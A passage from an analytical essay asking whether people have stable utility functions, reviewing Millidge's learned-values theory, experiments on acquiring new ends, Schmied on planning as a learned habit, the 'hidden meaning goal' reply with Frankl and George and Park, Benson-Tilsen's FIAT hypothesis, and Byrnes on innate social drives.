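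Approval and blame give her a reason to care about fairness. It is well established that when something turns out better than expected, the brain releases a burst of dopamine, a chemical that trains deeper regions called the basal ganglia to repeat what worked. Suppose her parents praise her for splitting a biscuit, for giving up the swing and for letting a friend choose the game. These acts have little in common except that they are fair, so her brain may attach the reward to fairness itself. She could then feel pleased about dividing marbles evenly, although nobody has ever praised her for that. Neuroscientists haven't shown that people come to care about fairness this way, and Millidge is extrapolating from simpler kinds of learning.

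His next step is more speculative. Hunger, cold and pain produce strong and frequent rewards and punishments, but an adult in a rich country has usually dealt with them early in the day and still has to decide what to do with the rest of it. Millidge suggests that she then falls back on asking "what should I do?" instead of "what do I need to do?" She can answer using her world model, which has learned what people in her position do and what others think of them. She then plans by imagining that she has done the right thing and working out the steps that would have led there.

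If this is right, social roles should influence people most when they are comfortable, and less when following those roles threatens their food or shelter. The villagers from earlier might stop feeding strangers during a famine. That would be weak evidence for Millidge's view, because someone with a fixed utility function would also give away less food when it was scarce. Hunger strikers are a problem for the prediction, since they give up food for a cause they learned about from others.

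The last step explains how the girl could still care about fairness at forty, when nobody is watching. The cortex sends signals to the regions that produce dopamine, so what we think can affect what we find rewarding. For instance, we can stop being afraid of a snake when we recognise that it's only a photograph. Millidge conjectures that the cortex can use this connection to create new rewards for concepts such as fairness. When the woman returns the extra change a shopkeeper gave her by mistake, her judgement that she acted fairly rewards her and makes her more likely to do it again. The connection exists, but it's uncertain whether it works this way for moral concepts.

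Even the idea that the brain learns mostly by prediction is open to dispute. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a proposal that evolution built many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex. It also describes a related proposal by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, that divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers the learning. If these proposals are right, evolution has more influence on which concepts a child learns than Millidge suggests.

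### How one idea passes its value to another

Millidge thinks the brain stores concepts in roughly the way a language model does, as vectors (lists of numbers), with related concepts close together. If so, a learned reward that is high for one concept will tend to be high for related concepts too.

Suppose two numbers are enough to describe each concept. Fairness is at (1, 0) and a new road toll is at (0, 1). A voter has learned a reward that is linear in these numbers:

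r(x, y) = 8x − 2y

Fairness scores 8 and the toll scores −2. Now a politician keeps calling it "the fair toll". Each time the voter hears the phrase, the toll moves a quarter of the remaining distance towards fairness. After one repetition it is at (0.25, 0.75) and scores 8 × 0.25 − 2 × 0.75 = 0.5. After two it is at (0.4375, 0.5625) and scores about 2.4. In general, after n repetitions the toll scores

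8 − 10 × 0.75ⁿ

which comes to about 5.6 after five repetitions and 7.4 after ten. The voter has learned nothing about traffic or who will pay, and her reward function hasn't changed. Only the position of the toll has.

Repetition could also move fairness towards the toll. If every repetition moved each a quarter of the way towards the other, the first would raise the toll to 0.5 but lower fairness from 8 to 5.5, and with enough repetitions both would end up at 3. A politician who attaches a popular value to an unpopular policy may therefore make the value less popular, especially among people who don't hold it firmly.

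Millidge uses this mechanism to explain propaganda, and why people's opinions on logically separate political questions tend to go together. If everyone who agrees with you about taxes also talks about prisons in a certain way, you come to link the two subjects. He thinks the process is also useful, because nobody can work out the value of everything from scratch, and it lets the girl recognise unfairness in a situation she has never met.

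At any one moment the voter's learned values are coherent, because her reward function gives every concept a single number. Contradictions can arise when the same act brings different concepts to mind. The woman from the village might welcome a chance to "offer a traveller a bed" but refuse to "let a strange man sleep in the flat". Something similar could explain preference reversals, if choosing between bets draws attention to the chance of winning and pricing them draws attention to the prize.

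### Six differences from a utility maximiser

Millidge lists six ways in which people seem to differ from utility maximisers, and he argues that his theory explains all of them.

People don't pursue most things very hard, apart from basic needs such as food and water. Millidge argues that this is because the brain has no part that searches for the best action according to a fixed utility function. It mostly stores behaviour that worked before, and it has had a lot of practice at getting food and water. One reader objected that athletes and company founders pursue their goals very hard. Millidge replied that people do pursue goals, but mainly with learned shortcuts, because calculating the best action each time would take too much effort. This argues against the claim that the brain computes a utility function, but a utility function might still describe what the shortcuts achieve.

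People often don't know what they want out of life. Millidge thinks this is because they get their ideas about a good life from a culture that offers several conflicting ones. A young man may hear from his parents that family comes first, from his teachers that he should make the most of his talents, and from his friends that he should travel. Millidge also thinks a utility maximiser would never face such uncertainty. That claim is too strong, because a person could have a definite utility function without knowing what it is, just as most cyclists can't explain how they stay upright.

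People's values also contradict one another and vary with the situation. Millidge says that nothing in the brain forces the rewards a person has learned to agree, and that people can live with the disagreement because it rarely keeps them from meeting basic needs such as food. *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, an earlier essay that also starts from how the brain makes predictions, treats the mind as a collection of interacting parts. On that model, a utility function may describe each part better than it describes the whole person. Someone may prize frankness at work and tact at her mother's dinner table, but a single function can fit both, as it did the hiker's thirst and fear. Different answers about the same dinner would be stronger evidence against a single function.

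Fourth, people act against the values they profess. A man might become a vegetarian after reading about factory farms and still find himself ordering bacon. The reading changed his concepts, but years of tasting bacon had trained his habits. Habits of thought can lag behind in the same way, so someone who left her church ten years ago may still feel guilty about working on Sunday. A defender of the utility-function view could say that the man's order shows what he really prefers and his vegetarianism is just talk. That is harder to believe if he is annoyed with himself afterwards and asks his wife to stop buying bacon.

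People also change their values, sometimes dramatically, after a conversation, a book or a move to a new place. Millidge says we should expect this from a brain that keeps learning everywhere and has no protected store for a fixed utility function. But some apparent changes in values are only changes in belief. Yudkowsky's Fred, for example, would switch from box A to box B on learning where the diamond was, without any change in his values. The best evidence for Millidge's view comes from people who start to care about something new without learning any relevant fact, perhaps because all their friends care about it.

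Most moral codes tell people to be honest, keep promises and respect their parents, rather than to maximise good consequences. Millidge thinks people learned these ideas by compressing a great deal of talk and experience, much as they learned what a chair is, and nobody expects "chair" to have a neat mathematical definition. A utility function over whole histories could accommodate such rules, but there seems to be little reason to think people have one in their heads.

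The reader who mentioned athletes also objected that coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's account of what people would want on reflection, captured what he was optimising for. Millidge answered that this was a perfect example of his theory. No innate reward responds to coherent extrapolated volition, an abstract idea that people pick up from reading and discussion, yet the reader cared about it. This is a good reply, and it shows that people can learn to value things very different from food and warmth, but it doesn't show that the learned value is incoherent.

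### Experiments on learning what to want

Millidge gives no experiments on how people acquire particular values. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) reviews such experiments and uses them to explain how a culture shapes what its members want.

They separate learning about means from learning about ends. A child in a kitchen may believe that opening the fridge will get her some chocolate with probability 0.9, and value the chocolate at 10 and everything else at 0. Opening the fridge is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to her. If she discovers that the chocolate is in the cupboard, she will stop opening the fridge only because she has learned about a means. If she stops liking chocolate, one of her ends has changed. A goal-directed person uses both kinds of knowledge to choose, so we can't tell which has changed just by seeing her walk past the fridge.

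Rigoli and Lennon describe two ways of acquiring ends. One is **conditioned reinforcement**, in which something neutral becomes valuable because it keeps appearing with something already valuable. In one experiment, researchers showed rats a visual cue just before giving them sugar water. They then made the rats ill after they drank it, so that sugar water lost its appeal. When the rats later had a lever that produced only the cue, they pressed it repeatedly, which suggests that the cue had become an end in itself.

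Children can learn this way by watching. In another experiment, one group of children did a task and saw a visual cue followed by a reward. A second group only watched other children do this, and a third group saw neither the cue nor the reward. Later, the first two groups were more likely than the third to do something that produced the cue, even though no reward followed.

The other way is **imitative incentive learning**, in which a person works out what somebody else wants and starts wanting it too. Children aged three to five first did a task that earned them a plastic disc for each correct answer, but the discs didn't affect their performance. They then watched other children receive discs, but could not see what those children did to earn them. When they returned to the task, the discs improved their performance. The discs had not been paired with anything the children already liked,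 so conditioned reinforcement doesn't obviously explain the change. Rigoli and Lennon suggest that the children inferred that their peers wanted discs and came to want them too.

The two mechanisms lead to different predictions about the woman from the village. If she came to value hospitality because travellers thanked her warmly, the value should fade as the thanks stop, and grateful guests in the city could sustain it. If she copied it from her neighbours, she might lose it among neighbours who don't share it, even if her guests are grateful.

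The experiments are good evidence that people and animals can acquire new ends, but valuing lights or plastic discs is very different from valuing justice. The children in the disc experiment may also have wanted the discs only as a means. They saw adults handing out discs and may have guessed that the discs were worth something or that earning one would please the adults. Rigoli and Lennon raise the same doubt about people who copy a celebrity's haircut, who may have come to like the haircut itself or may just hope that it will make them popular. Researchers don't yet know when this kind of copying creates a new end.

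The mechanisms can also work together. Rigoli and Lennon give the example of medieval French serfs. A serf whose lord punished him for disobedience could come to value obedience through conditioned reinforcement. He could also learn from hearing what happened to others, and folk tales would have spread such lessons widely. And he could copy the obedience of the serfs around him. People tend to copy those who are similar to them, skilled or of high status, and Rigoli and Lennon suspect that serfs copied other serfs more than nobles because nobles seemed too different to be models.

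When society changes, new rewards and punishments can push people towards new values while imitation holds them back, because most of the people they could copy still have the old ones. Rigoli and Lennon speculate that this happened at the start of the Industrial Revolution in England. A few employers profited from new machines and came to value innovation, but many others kept to the guilds' values of tradition and regulation. Imitation may also explain how a ritual or taboo can survive for centuries after it stops benefiting anyone, particularly if it is little burden to keep up.

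Historical cases like these fit the theory but do little to confirm it. After the Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, landlords were short of workers and peasants revolted more often. Rigoli and Lennon interpret this as peasants coming to want freedom. Stigler and Becker, who explain changes in behaviour by changes in circumstances, could say that peasants had always wanted freedom and now had the bargaining power to demand it. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know what peasants wanted before the plague, when asking for it was dangerous.

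### Planning as a learned habit

In *Social agency*, an essay written in 2023 and published in 2026, Elias Schmied argues that long-term planning is a collection of habits that people pick up from one another. This goes further than the claim that people learn their goals from others, which would still allow them to be born with a general ability to plan for any goal.

A teenager may look at universities because that's what everyone does in the last year of school, rather than to work out how to achieve her long-term goals. Schmied thinks all long-term planning is like this, only less obviously. Even someone who carefully checks her own reasoning learned to do so because she wanted to be a careful and exceptional person, and had picked up from others what such people do.

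Schmied argues in part that the brain would find it hard to learn long-term planning from results. If you order a cake today and it arrives in a week, you will have done thousands of other things by the time you enjoy it, and your brain has to work out which action led to the cake. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem. Schmied argues that the brain doesn't solve it for long-term plans, and that you order the cake because you have learned from other people that ordering food is something people do and that the food then arrives.

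If so, it's puzzling that people's plans work as well as they do. Schmied's explanation is that people copy those who succeed. Over thousands of years, habits that happened to achieve something brought people status, so others copied those habits more. Someone who founds a company today can copy a whole role, which includes working hard, asking for help and telling a story about where the company is going. Schmied imagines that an animal as clever as a human, but with less of an inborn need for approval, would become very good at getting around and feeding itself but would never learn to plan in general.

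Schmied admits to barely knowing the relevant fields and relies heavily on introspection, which is weak evidence because people may not notice most of what their brains do when they plan. One reader of the essay pointed out that a person locked in a room with a pack of cards and the rules of solitaire would surely get better at the game, so people can learn some things without copying anyone. The reader also thought that a few general habits, such as checking your reasoning, help with almost any goal, but allowed that people might learn even those from a teacher.

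Solitaire is a hard case for the strongest version of the claim, but a player finds out within minutes whether a strategy worked, and Schmied is talking about plans that take weeks or years. Schmied also accepts that people can imagine how a dream job would feel and work backwards to the steps that would get them there. This leaves the weaker claim that people rely mostly on learned stories for long-term planning, and on calculation less than we think. Millidge is more moderate. He also thinks people have to learn how to plan, but he thinks they learn by being rewarded when their plans succeed, and that the planning they learn is real, though slow.

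Schmied's claim affects how we should interpret people's behaviour. If a student applies to medical school because everyone in her family did, her years of hard work are poor evidence that she wants to be a doctor. An observer who assumed she had compared medicine with other careers would greatly overestimate her desire to be one.

### Whether words matter so much

Millidge describes values as linguistic concepts, and Byrnes objected to the emphasis on language. Many words have two meanings, and people can easily value one and not the other. Some people can't put their values into words, and some have much less of an inner voice than others, but they still have values. So Byrnes saw no reason to treat words differently from other concepts.

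Millidge largely agreed. He said that by "linguistic" he meant abstract, high-level concepts, which mostly line up with our words because language has shaped them. This considerable concession doesn't affect the claim that people learn values from one another. The children who came to want plastic discs learned to by watching, without needing an explanation. But the concession does mean that what people say and write may leave out some of what they value. For example, a villager may never mention that a guest should eat first if everyone she knows already follows that custom.

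Byrnes also disagreed that rewards become sparse once people are warm and fed, since he puts impressing friends in the same category as eating when hungry. Millidge accepted that status is rewarding in itself but said people seek it through whatever their culture admires.

### Values that are good at spreading

If people learn their values from talk, the values that last will be the ones people pass on, which may not be the ones that do the most good. Imagine two creeds with 100 followers each. One tells its followers to spend their free evenings helping their neighbours, and grows by 10% a year because some of the neighbours join. The other tells its followers to spend those evenings recruiting, and grows by 30% a year. After ten years the first has about 260 followers and the second about 1,380. A child born into this society will probably learn to value recruiting, even though the first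 creed did more for everybody.

A commenter on Millidge's essay, who also wrote *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, suspected that spoken values sometimes spread by redirecting a deeper drive. For example, a series of arguments may lead a compassionate person, step by step, to conclude that the best way to help others is to recruit more people to the movement that makes those arguments. The commenter also worried that the part of the mind that narrates and justifies our actions focuses especially on society's rules. Anyone who learned human values from that part would learn a lot about norms but might miss much of what people care about.

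Millidge agreed that this happens to people but doubted that it's necessarily bad. Nobody is born caring about prison reform or the future of the planet, so anyone who comes to care about them must do so through a motive they already have. That is true, so we can't condemn a value just because it draws on compassion. But it doesn't help us tell a cause that directs compassion well from one that exploits it.

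Rigoli and Lennon's account suggests one limit on the problem. A value that makes its holders hungry, ill or lonely gives them bad experiences, and conditioned reinforcement should gradually turn them against it. This effect is weaker when the harm is small, comes late or falls on other people. A creed that takes up a few of its followers' evenings each week could survive for a long time, as taboos do.

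Millidge's essay acknowledged that values change over time according to how well they spread, and that people add to this process by writing moral philosophy. He set this aside because he was interested in present values, but returned to it in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), a talk on whether human values could survive among many competing AIs.

### Whether a coherent morality could still exist

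Millidge writes that philosophers who try to turn people's values into a coherent system are bound to fail because no such system exists. He compares them to linguists who want a set of rules that captures every quirk of a language. In his view, only a complete record of everything people had said could do that.

Byrnes thought this was too strong. He would say only that we have no particular reason to expect philosophers to succeed, though they might get lucky. Millidge accepted the correction, saying he gave them very low odds but didn't consider success logically impossible.

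Millidge's theory supports only the weaker claim. If people picked up their values from many sources and nothing made those values agree, we shouldn't expect to find a consistent system underneath them. But people can make a consistent system out of untidy materials. Merchants and surveyors had useful rules for measuring land long before anyone organised geometry into axioms. Millidge also says that values are highly compressible, so a fairly short description can capture most of them. Such a description could be useful without being complete, just as a grammar book can teach someone a language without covering every sentence.

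Another reader suggested that the system would be harder to build if it had to preserve nearly everything people now do and believe, and easier if it could contain many separate values. Finding a single principle that explains all human behaviour is probably hopeless. A system with a dozen principles that let people give up some of their current opinions might well be possible, but then several such systems could fit a person about equally well, and people would disagree about which to adopt.

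## The reply that people are maximising a hidden goal of finding meaning

Someone who believes in a hidden utility function can accept almost everything Beren Millidge says about how people pick up their values and still reject his conclusion that people aren't utility maximisers. They can reply that people take up values from others because living by those values makes life meaningful. On this view, the girl who learned to care about fairness, the serf who came to value obedience and the student who followed her family into medicine all wanted meaning. They learned a means of finding it from other people, much as a child learns which cupboard holds the chocolate.

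The **meaning goal** is a single hidden goal that people supposedly have, which is to find their lives or actions meaningful. If everyone has this goal and it never changes, people have a utility function, no matter how much their particular values differ between villages or decades. Stigler and Becker similarly explained a growing love of music by an unchanging taste for music appreciation.

Other goals fit the argument equally well. *Contra hard moral anti-realism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels. It describes values as starting out as rules of thumb that reliably lead to better feelings in the long run, and says that social pressures then affect which ones survive. So when the woman from the village feeds a stranger, we could say that she wants meaning, pleasant feelings or her neighbours' approval. The argument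 alone can't show which of these she wants, or that she wants only one.

### Whether culture changes the goal

Suppose a person chooses the life ℓ with the highest value of

M(ℓ; c)

where M measures how meaningful a life would be to her and c is what her culture counts as meaningful. Whether she has a stable utility function depends on what c does in this formula. Give the woman from the village two possible lives, with made-up scores:

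| | In the village | In the city |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting strangers | 8 | 2 |
| Building a career | 3 | 9 |

She hosts strangers in the village and builds a career in the city. A single function may contain all four numbers, with her culture as one of its inputs. Moving to the city then changes her choice without changing what she ultimately wants, just as a rise in the price of bread changes what a shopper buys. Or the village may have given her a function with the scores 8 and 3, which the city gradually replaced with one with the scores 2 and 9. In that case she has no stable utility function.

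An observer who never leaves the village can't tell these explanations apart, because both predict her choice of hosting over a career. Following her to the city doesn't help much, because both also predict that she will choose the career once she has settled there.

It would help to see her choose between the cultures themselves. Suppose that before she leaves, a friend convinces her that after a few years in the city she will have a career and find it more meaningful than she now finds hosting. If one function covers both cultures, she compares the career's 9 with hosting's 8 and moves. If she has only the village's function, a career scores 3 wherever she pursues it, so she stays. Real people also move for higher wages or to get away from their relatives, so one departure would prove little. But the two explanations make different predictions about people who know how a move will change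 them.

Culture might also be a source of information. Perhaps some lives are in fact more meaningful than others, and other people's opinions help the woman discover which, as reviews help someone choose a restaurant. The function is then just M(ℓ), and she picks the life with the highest expected score given what she has heard. Her utility function is stable because only her beliefs change. But if the villagers' opinions were evidence about how to live, they are still evidence after she leaves. Someone who trusted both places equally would reach a view somewhere between theirs, whereas the woman has lost her sense of duty. The defender has to say that she had reason to trust the city more.

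If culture changes the function a person maximises, she may maximise meaning in every year of her life and still have no single function for an AI to learn. Any behaviour maximises some function, so calling that function "meaning" is informative only if we can measure meaning separately from her choices.

### What psychologists have found about meaning

The psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who survived Auschwitz, called the striving for meaning "the primary motivational force in man" in *Logotherapy in a Nutshell*, an essay published with his book *Man's Search for Meaning*. He contrasted this "will to meaning" with the drive for pleasure in Freud's psychology and the striving for superiority in Alfred Adler's.

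Frankl cites a French poll in which 89% of people said that a person needs something to live for, and 61% said there was something or someone they would die for. When he repeated the poll among patients and staff at his hospital department in Vienna, the results differed by only 2%. He also cites a survey of 7,948 students at 48 American colleges, in which 78% said their first goal was to find a purpose and meaning in life, while 16% rated making a lot of money as very important.

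These figures suggest that meaning matters to many people, but not that it is the only thing they want. A father who tells a pollster he would die for his daughter is saying that she matters to him. He hasn't said he would die for the sense of meaning she gives him, which his death would end. The students preferred meaning to money, but they might still care about their friends for their friends' sake.

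One of Frankl's cases has the same ambiguity. An American diplomat came to him after five years of psychoanalysis. He was unhappy in his career and found it hard to go along with his country's foreign policy. His analyst had told him that he unconsciously hated his father. Frankl decided that the job was frustrating the man's will to meaning. The diplomat changed careers and was still content more than five years later. He may have lacked meaning, or he may just not have wanted to help carry out a policy he disliked.

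Frankl also gives little support to the claim that people adopt others' values in order to find meaning. He thinks humans long ago lost the instincts that tell animals what to do, and the traditions that once guided them are now fading. People who don't know what they want then do what others do, or what others want them to do. But Frankl treats this conformity as a symptom of lacking meaning, not as a way to find it.

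Frankl gives the reply more support when he compares the meaning of life to the best move in chess. He says that the best move depends on the position, and that the meaning of a person's life likewise changes from day to day. He intends this to discourage people from looking for one abstract meaning, yet a chess player who makes a different move in every position is always trying to win. A defender of the reply could say that people likewise pursue the single goal of finding meaning through different choices. But the rules of chess define winning before the game begins, and nobody has written such a rule for meaning.

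The psychological paper *Meaning in Life as Comprehension, Purpose, and Mattering* (George and Park, 2016) divides meaning into three parts. A person has comprehension if her life makes sense to her and the things in it fit together. She has purpose if goals she values direct and motivate her, and mattering if she feels that her existence is significant and makes a difference to the world.

George and Park developed a questionnaire, *The Multidimensional Existential Meaning Scale* (2016), to measure the three parts separately. They wrote 43 statements, had eight experts judge them, and tested the revised set on three groups of American undergraduates, ending up with 15. The students' answers separated into the three parts, and each part improved predictions of other measures. The parts also correlated with different traits. For instance, George and Park expected dogmatic people to score higher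 on comprehension in particular, since dismissing awkward evidence helps the world make sense, and people willing to die for their country to score higher on mattering.

A single function can combine comprehension, purpose and mattering, but something has to determine how much each one counts. Suppose a woman can write a history of her home town or work as a doctor in a war zone. The history scores 9 for comprehension, 6 for purpose and 3 for mattering. The medical work scores 3, 6 and 9, because the war makes no sense to her but her patients need her. Both lives total 18. If comprehension counts double, the history scores higher, by 27 to 21. If mattering counts double, the medical work scores higher by the same margin. If she learned from other people how much each part should count, then her culture has changed M itself. Surveys of how much meaning students feel don't show where those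 weights come from.

George and Park also criticise earlier research because many questionnaires ask people to agree or disagree with statements such as "At present, I find my life very meaningful" without explaining what "meaningful" means. One student may be thinking of her faith and another of his exam results. If both say they want a meaningful life, they may be using the same word for different goals.

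### Reading a goal into one's own past

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI alignment as tsvibt, has a different idea of how people find a direction in life. In *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* (2022), he suggests that people look back at their behaviour, ask what a coherent agent would have been trying to do by behaving that way, and adopt the answer as a goal. He calls this the FIAT hypothesis, for "Fictitious Imputed Adopted Telos" (*telos* is Greek for an end or purpose).

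The process starts with behaviour that people don't choose. A baby cries when hungry, turns away from pain and looks at faces. As she grows, she interprets some of this behaviour as aimed at something and begins to pursue that aim more deliberately. This gives her new behaviour to interpret. She also interprets other people's behaviour, especially her parents'. The woman from the village may have carried plates to travellers as a child because her mother told her to. Later she concludes that she must be the sort of person who looks after travellers, and starts going out to find them.

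Benson-Tilsen lists several things the hypothesis might explain. People who have agreed to display a small sign are much more likely to agree later to a big, ugly one with a similar message, perhaps because they now think the cause is important to them. People keep putting money into failing projects, as if their past spending showed that the project was worthwhile. Someone who helps a neighbour may come to care about her. A person who has spent years earning money to buy things may start to want money for its own sake.

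All of these have other explanations, as he acknowledges, and some of the evidence counts against the hypothesis. People who have done something good sometimes feel free to do something bad afterwards, whereas the hypothesis predicts more good behaviour. He also considers the fear of snakes. Infants take a special interest in snakes without clearly being afraid of them, but many adults are afraid. Children may notice their own interest and conclude that snakes must be dangerous, but this doesn't explain why they don't conclude that snakes are good to eat, or why they don't become afraid of faces, which interest them too.

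This reply lacks a rule for choosing between interpretations. The woman who carried plates could conclude that she is generous or that she is obedient, since her childhood behaviour fits both. If she decides she is generous, she might volunteer at a shelter when she reaches the city, and if she decides she is obedient, she will do whatever people there expect. Benson-Tilsen says that even calling his idea a hypothesis may be presumptuous, because it isn't obvious how to get distinct predictions from it.

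He does offer one comparison that an experimenter could use. People who only pretend to hold a value to impress others should mostly stop when nobody is watching, whereas people who have adopted the value should carry on. This would separate adopted values from pretended ones, but it wouldn't show that people adopted them by interpreting their own past, because Millidge's girl also goes on being fair in private.

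One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay looked for a counterexample to it. This would be someone who surprised even themselves by doing something they had never seen others do, and who achieved a goal they seem to have had all along by doing it. The commenter suggested Christopher Thomas Knight, who went to live alone in the woods, and men who had sex with men in the 1800s. Someone replied that instincts might make a man feel good around another man and seek him out, and that he could then build up the goal of being with him from his own behaviour. The person who replied admitted that this was a poor explanation, since it doesn't explain why people don't fall in love with everyone they do a favour for. Inborn attraction seems a simpler explanation of these men's behaviour.

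Another commenter thought that people don't need a special process for adopting goals, because they treat moral principles much as they treat scientific hypotheses. Someone who minds being lied to may feel that she shouldn't lie to others. When she has to explain this to her child, she may say that people shouldn't treat others in ways they wouldn't like to be treated. She finds that this principle also explains why stealing is wrong, so she trusts it more, and she revises it when she meets a case where it fails. On this view, people can make their values more coherent without first deciding what goal they were pursuing.

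If Benson-Tilsen is right, a person's values may become more coherent over time, but her earlier behaviour does not determine which coherent goal she ends up with. He suggests that people ask about the meaning of life when this process is "spinning its wheels" because they are trying to interpret everything at once instead of one part of their behaviour. The search for meaning would then be a by-product of how people form goals.

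### Making goals and having one

A defender of the meaning goal might say that this process has a goal of its own, such as making life coherent or meaningful, and that this goal is the utility function we were looking for. In his essay, Benson-Tilsen asks whether we can attribute specific goals to the process, but leaves the question open. In a later essay, *Ah Motiva 2*, he calls the process a metavalue, meaning something that creates, destroys or otherwise modifies values.

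We can write such a process as

g′ = F(h, g)

where g is a person's present goals, h is what she has done so far, and g′ is the goals she has next. A utility function has a different job, which is to rank outcomes. F tells us that a childhood of carrying plates leads to a love of hospitality and that a childhood of tending goats leads to a love of animals. It doesn't tell us that either result is better than the other. For F to be maximising something, it would have to produce whichever goals score highest on some fixed scale, and we would need to say what that scale is.

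Benson-Tilsen gives the example of valuing a parliament. People can want a parliament to settle the budget without being committed to any particular budget. The same procedure can produce a high tax one year and a low one the next. He notes that somebody could afterwards construct a ranking of possible worlds from the parliament's decisions. But that ranking would only record the results, and nobody could have used it to work out the next vote without going through the debate.

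Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but it gave them many separate desires instead of that single goal. *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay on why this happened, says that people who wanted only to pass on their genes would stop eating fatty food once they learned that it no longer helped them do so, and wouldn't have invented condoms or cookies. In the same way, people might tend to keep the values that make life feel meaningful, yet want the things they value, such as justice or their children's happiness, rather than the feeling. Even *Contra hard moral anti-realism*, which traces values back to pleasant feelings, says that evolution didn't turn people into maximisers of pleasant feelings.

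So the feeling of meaning might be part of a person's reward function without becoming what she wants, just as praise trained the girl to be fair without becoming her reason for being fair.

Some people do pursue meaning as a goal. A newly retired man may try a choir, then a church, then an allotment, and keep whichever makes him feel that his life has a point. But he is unusual, and most people who sing in choirs would say they do it because they like singing.

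### The parent and the pill

Suppose a mother finds caring for her daughter deeply meaningful, and a doctor offers her a pill that would make counting blades of grass feel just as meaningful. The pill has no side effects, there is a large lawn outside, and someone kind will look after the girl.

If the mother wants only to find her life meaningful, she has no reason to object to the pill, and she should be eager to take it if it would make counting grass slightly more meaningful than caring for her daughter. Yet most parents would probably refuse, and many would be horrified. The obvious explanation is that the mother values her daughter, and that her sense of meaning comes from caring for someone she values.

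A defender can reply that the mother judges the offer by her present sense of meaning. Suppose that caring for her daughter now scores 9 and counting grass scores 0, and that the pill would raise counting grass to 10. Someone who wanted only to feel as much meaning as possible would compare 10 with 9 and take the pill. The mother uses today's scores, compares 0 with 9, and refuses, so she could still be maximising meaning as she now judges it.

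This explains her refusal, but it gives up the stable utility function the reply was meant to defend. The pill would replace the scores she judges by, so she would choose differently afterwards. Moving to the city may have done the same to the woman from the village, but more slowly. And if her present sense of meaning gives 9 to her daughter and 0 to grass, saying that she maximises it adds nothing to saying that she cares about her daughter and not about grass.

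The defender could instead say that meaning is more than a feeling. The philosopher Susan Wolf (2007) argues that we can't conceive of meaning without treating judgements of value as in some way objective. Frankl, too, says that people discover meaning in the world, not inside their own minds. If so, counting grass would still waste the mother's life even if it felt wonderful, and she is right to refuse. This makes the meaning goal stable, because neither a pill nor a culture can change what is really worth doing. But then caring for her daughter is meaningful because her daughter has worth, so the mother has to value her daughter for some reason other than meaning. Wolf also treats meaning as a third kind of value that a life can have, distinct from happiness and morality, so her view doesn't support the claim that people have just one goal.

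People may also refuse the pill for reasons that have little to do with their values, such as distrust of the doctor offering it. We can check for this by reversing the case. Suppose a woman took the pill years ago, has counted grass happily ever since, and is now offered an antidote that would make her care about her daughter again. If she refuses as firmly as the mother did, perhaps people just stick with whatever they now care about, or dislike having their minds changed. If she is tempted because she thinks her daughter matters regardless of her own feelings, that would suggest that some of her values survived the pill.

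People sometimes try to find more meaning in what they already do. A hospital cleaner might decide to think of his work as protecting patients from infection, and enjoy it more. He would probably welcome a pill that helped him do this. But he isn't giving up anyone he loves, so his choice shows only that meaning is one of the things he wants. An AI that maximised people's felt meaning would offer the pill to the mother as readily as to the cleaner.

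### Predictions that would give the claim content

The idea that people are maximising meaning would be stronger if it ruled out some behaviour. That requires a measure of meaning that doesn't depend on what people choose, and George and Park's questionnaire might be a starting point.

If people want only meaning, they should accept one source of it in place of another. Psychologists who hold the meaning maintenance model similarly claim that people whose sense of meaning is threatened in one part of life compensate by holding more firmly to beliefs or commitments in another. But people can compensate for a loss without replacing what they lost. A widower who joins a choir might, after a year, score as highly on the questionnaire as he did when his wife was alive. If he would still give up the choir to have her back, even if he expected no gain in meaning, he wants something that the questionnaire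 doesn't measure.

Frankl describes a different kind of substitution, in which people who can't find meaning turn to power, money or pleasure. A defender of the hidden-goal view might see these as poor substitutes for meaning, but people could equally want them anyway and pursue them more when they have nothing they would rather do.

People who want meaning should also be willing to sacrifice other things for it, but they might make the same sacrifices for other reasons. After the guards at Auschwitz confiscated the manuscript of his first book, Frankl, ill with typhus in another camp, made notes on scraps of paper so that he could write it again. He may have done this for the sense of meaning it gave him, or because he cared about the book itself. A sharper test is whether people would sacrifice meaning for something else. Suppose a father can arrange for his daughter to have a very good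 life in which she never learns that he helped her, or a slightly worse one in which he is important to her. The second would give him a much stronger sense that he matters. If he chooses the first, and expects to feel emptier for it, he isn't maximising his own sense of meaning.

It also matters whether people can have enough meaning. *Beyond the Search for Meaning*, a review of psychological research, describes meaning in life as "a surprisingly common human experience" that comes from everyday circumstances. If more meaning adds little once a person has plenty, then people with close families and satisfying jobs should be less willing to give up money or free time for a new source of it than people who feel their lives are empty. Those who have plenty must also have other reasons for most of what they do, since they still choose between jobs, friends and places to live. If people can never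 have enough, those with happy families should keep looking for meaning as hard as ever, and it is difficult to explain why so many of them spend the evening watching television. A defender can choose either version, but has to choose before seeing how people behave.

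## The view that inborn drives fix what people value

Someone may spend the evening watching television because she is tired, wants to know how the story ends and likes sitting next to her husband. If evolution gave her many separate drives, none of these reasons has to serve a larger goal such as meaning.

People who explain values by innate drives accept that we learn a great deal from one another. But they think this learning has to start from things we already find good or bad, and that these inborn likes and dislikes limit or even determine what we end up valuing.

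### Being liked as a basic reward

Steven Byrnes thinks the brain uses a form of reinforcement learning, though he says nobody has yet invented the exact form. One part of the brain generates possible thoughts and actions, another predicts how good each one will be, and a built-in reward function corrects the predictions. This function has many terms. For example, it rewards eating when hungry and penalizes pain and suffocation. Some terms are social, including one he loosely describes as a drive to feel liked or admired.

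Byrnes puts this drive in the same category as hunger. He discusses a person being tortured for a secret. Suppose that giving it up scores 0, the pain of staying silent scores −8, and the thought of her friends' admiration scores 10. She stays silent, because 10 − 8 = 2, which is more than 0. If the pain worsens to −12, she talks. Byrnes's account can also explain hunger strikes, which were a problem for Beren Millidge's idea that social roles influence people less when food is short. A hunger striker's comrades admire her, and Byrnes considers that admiration as real a reward as food.

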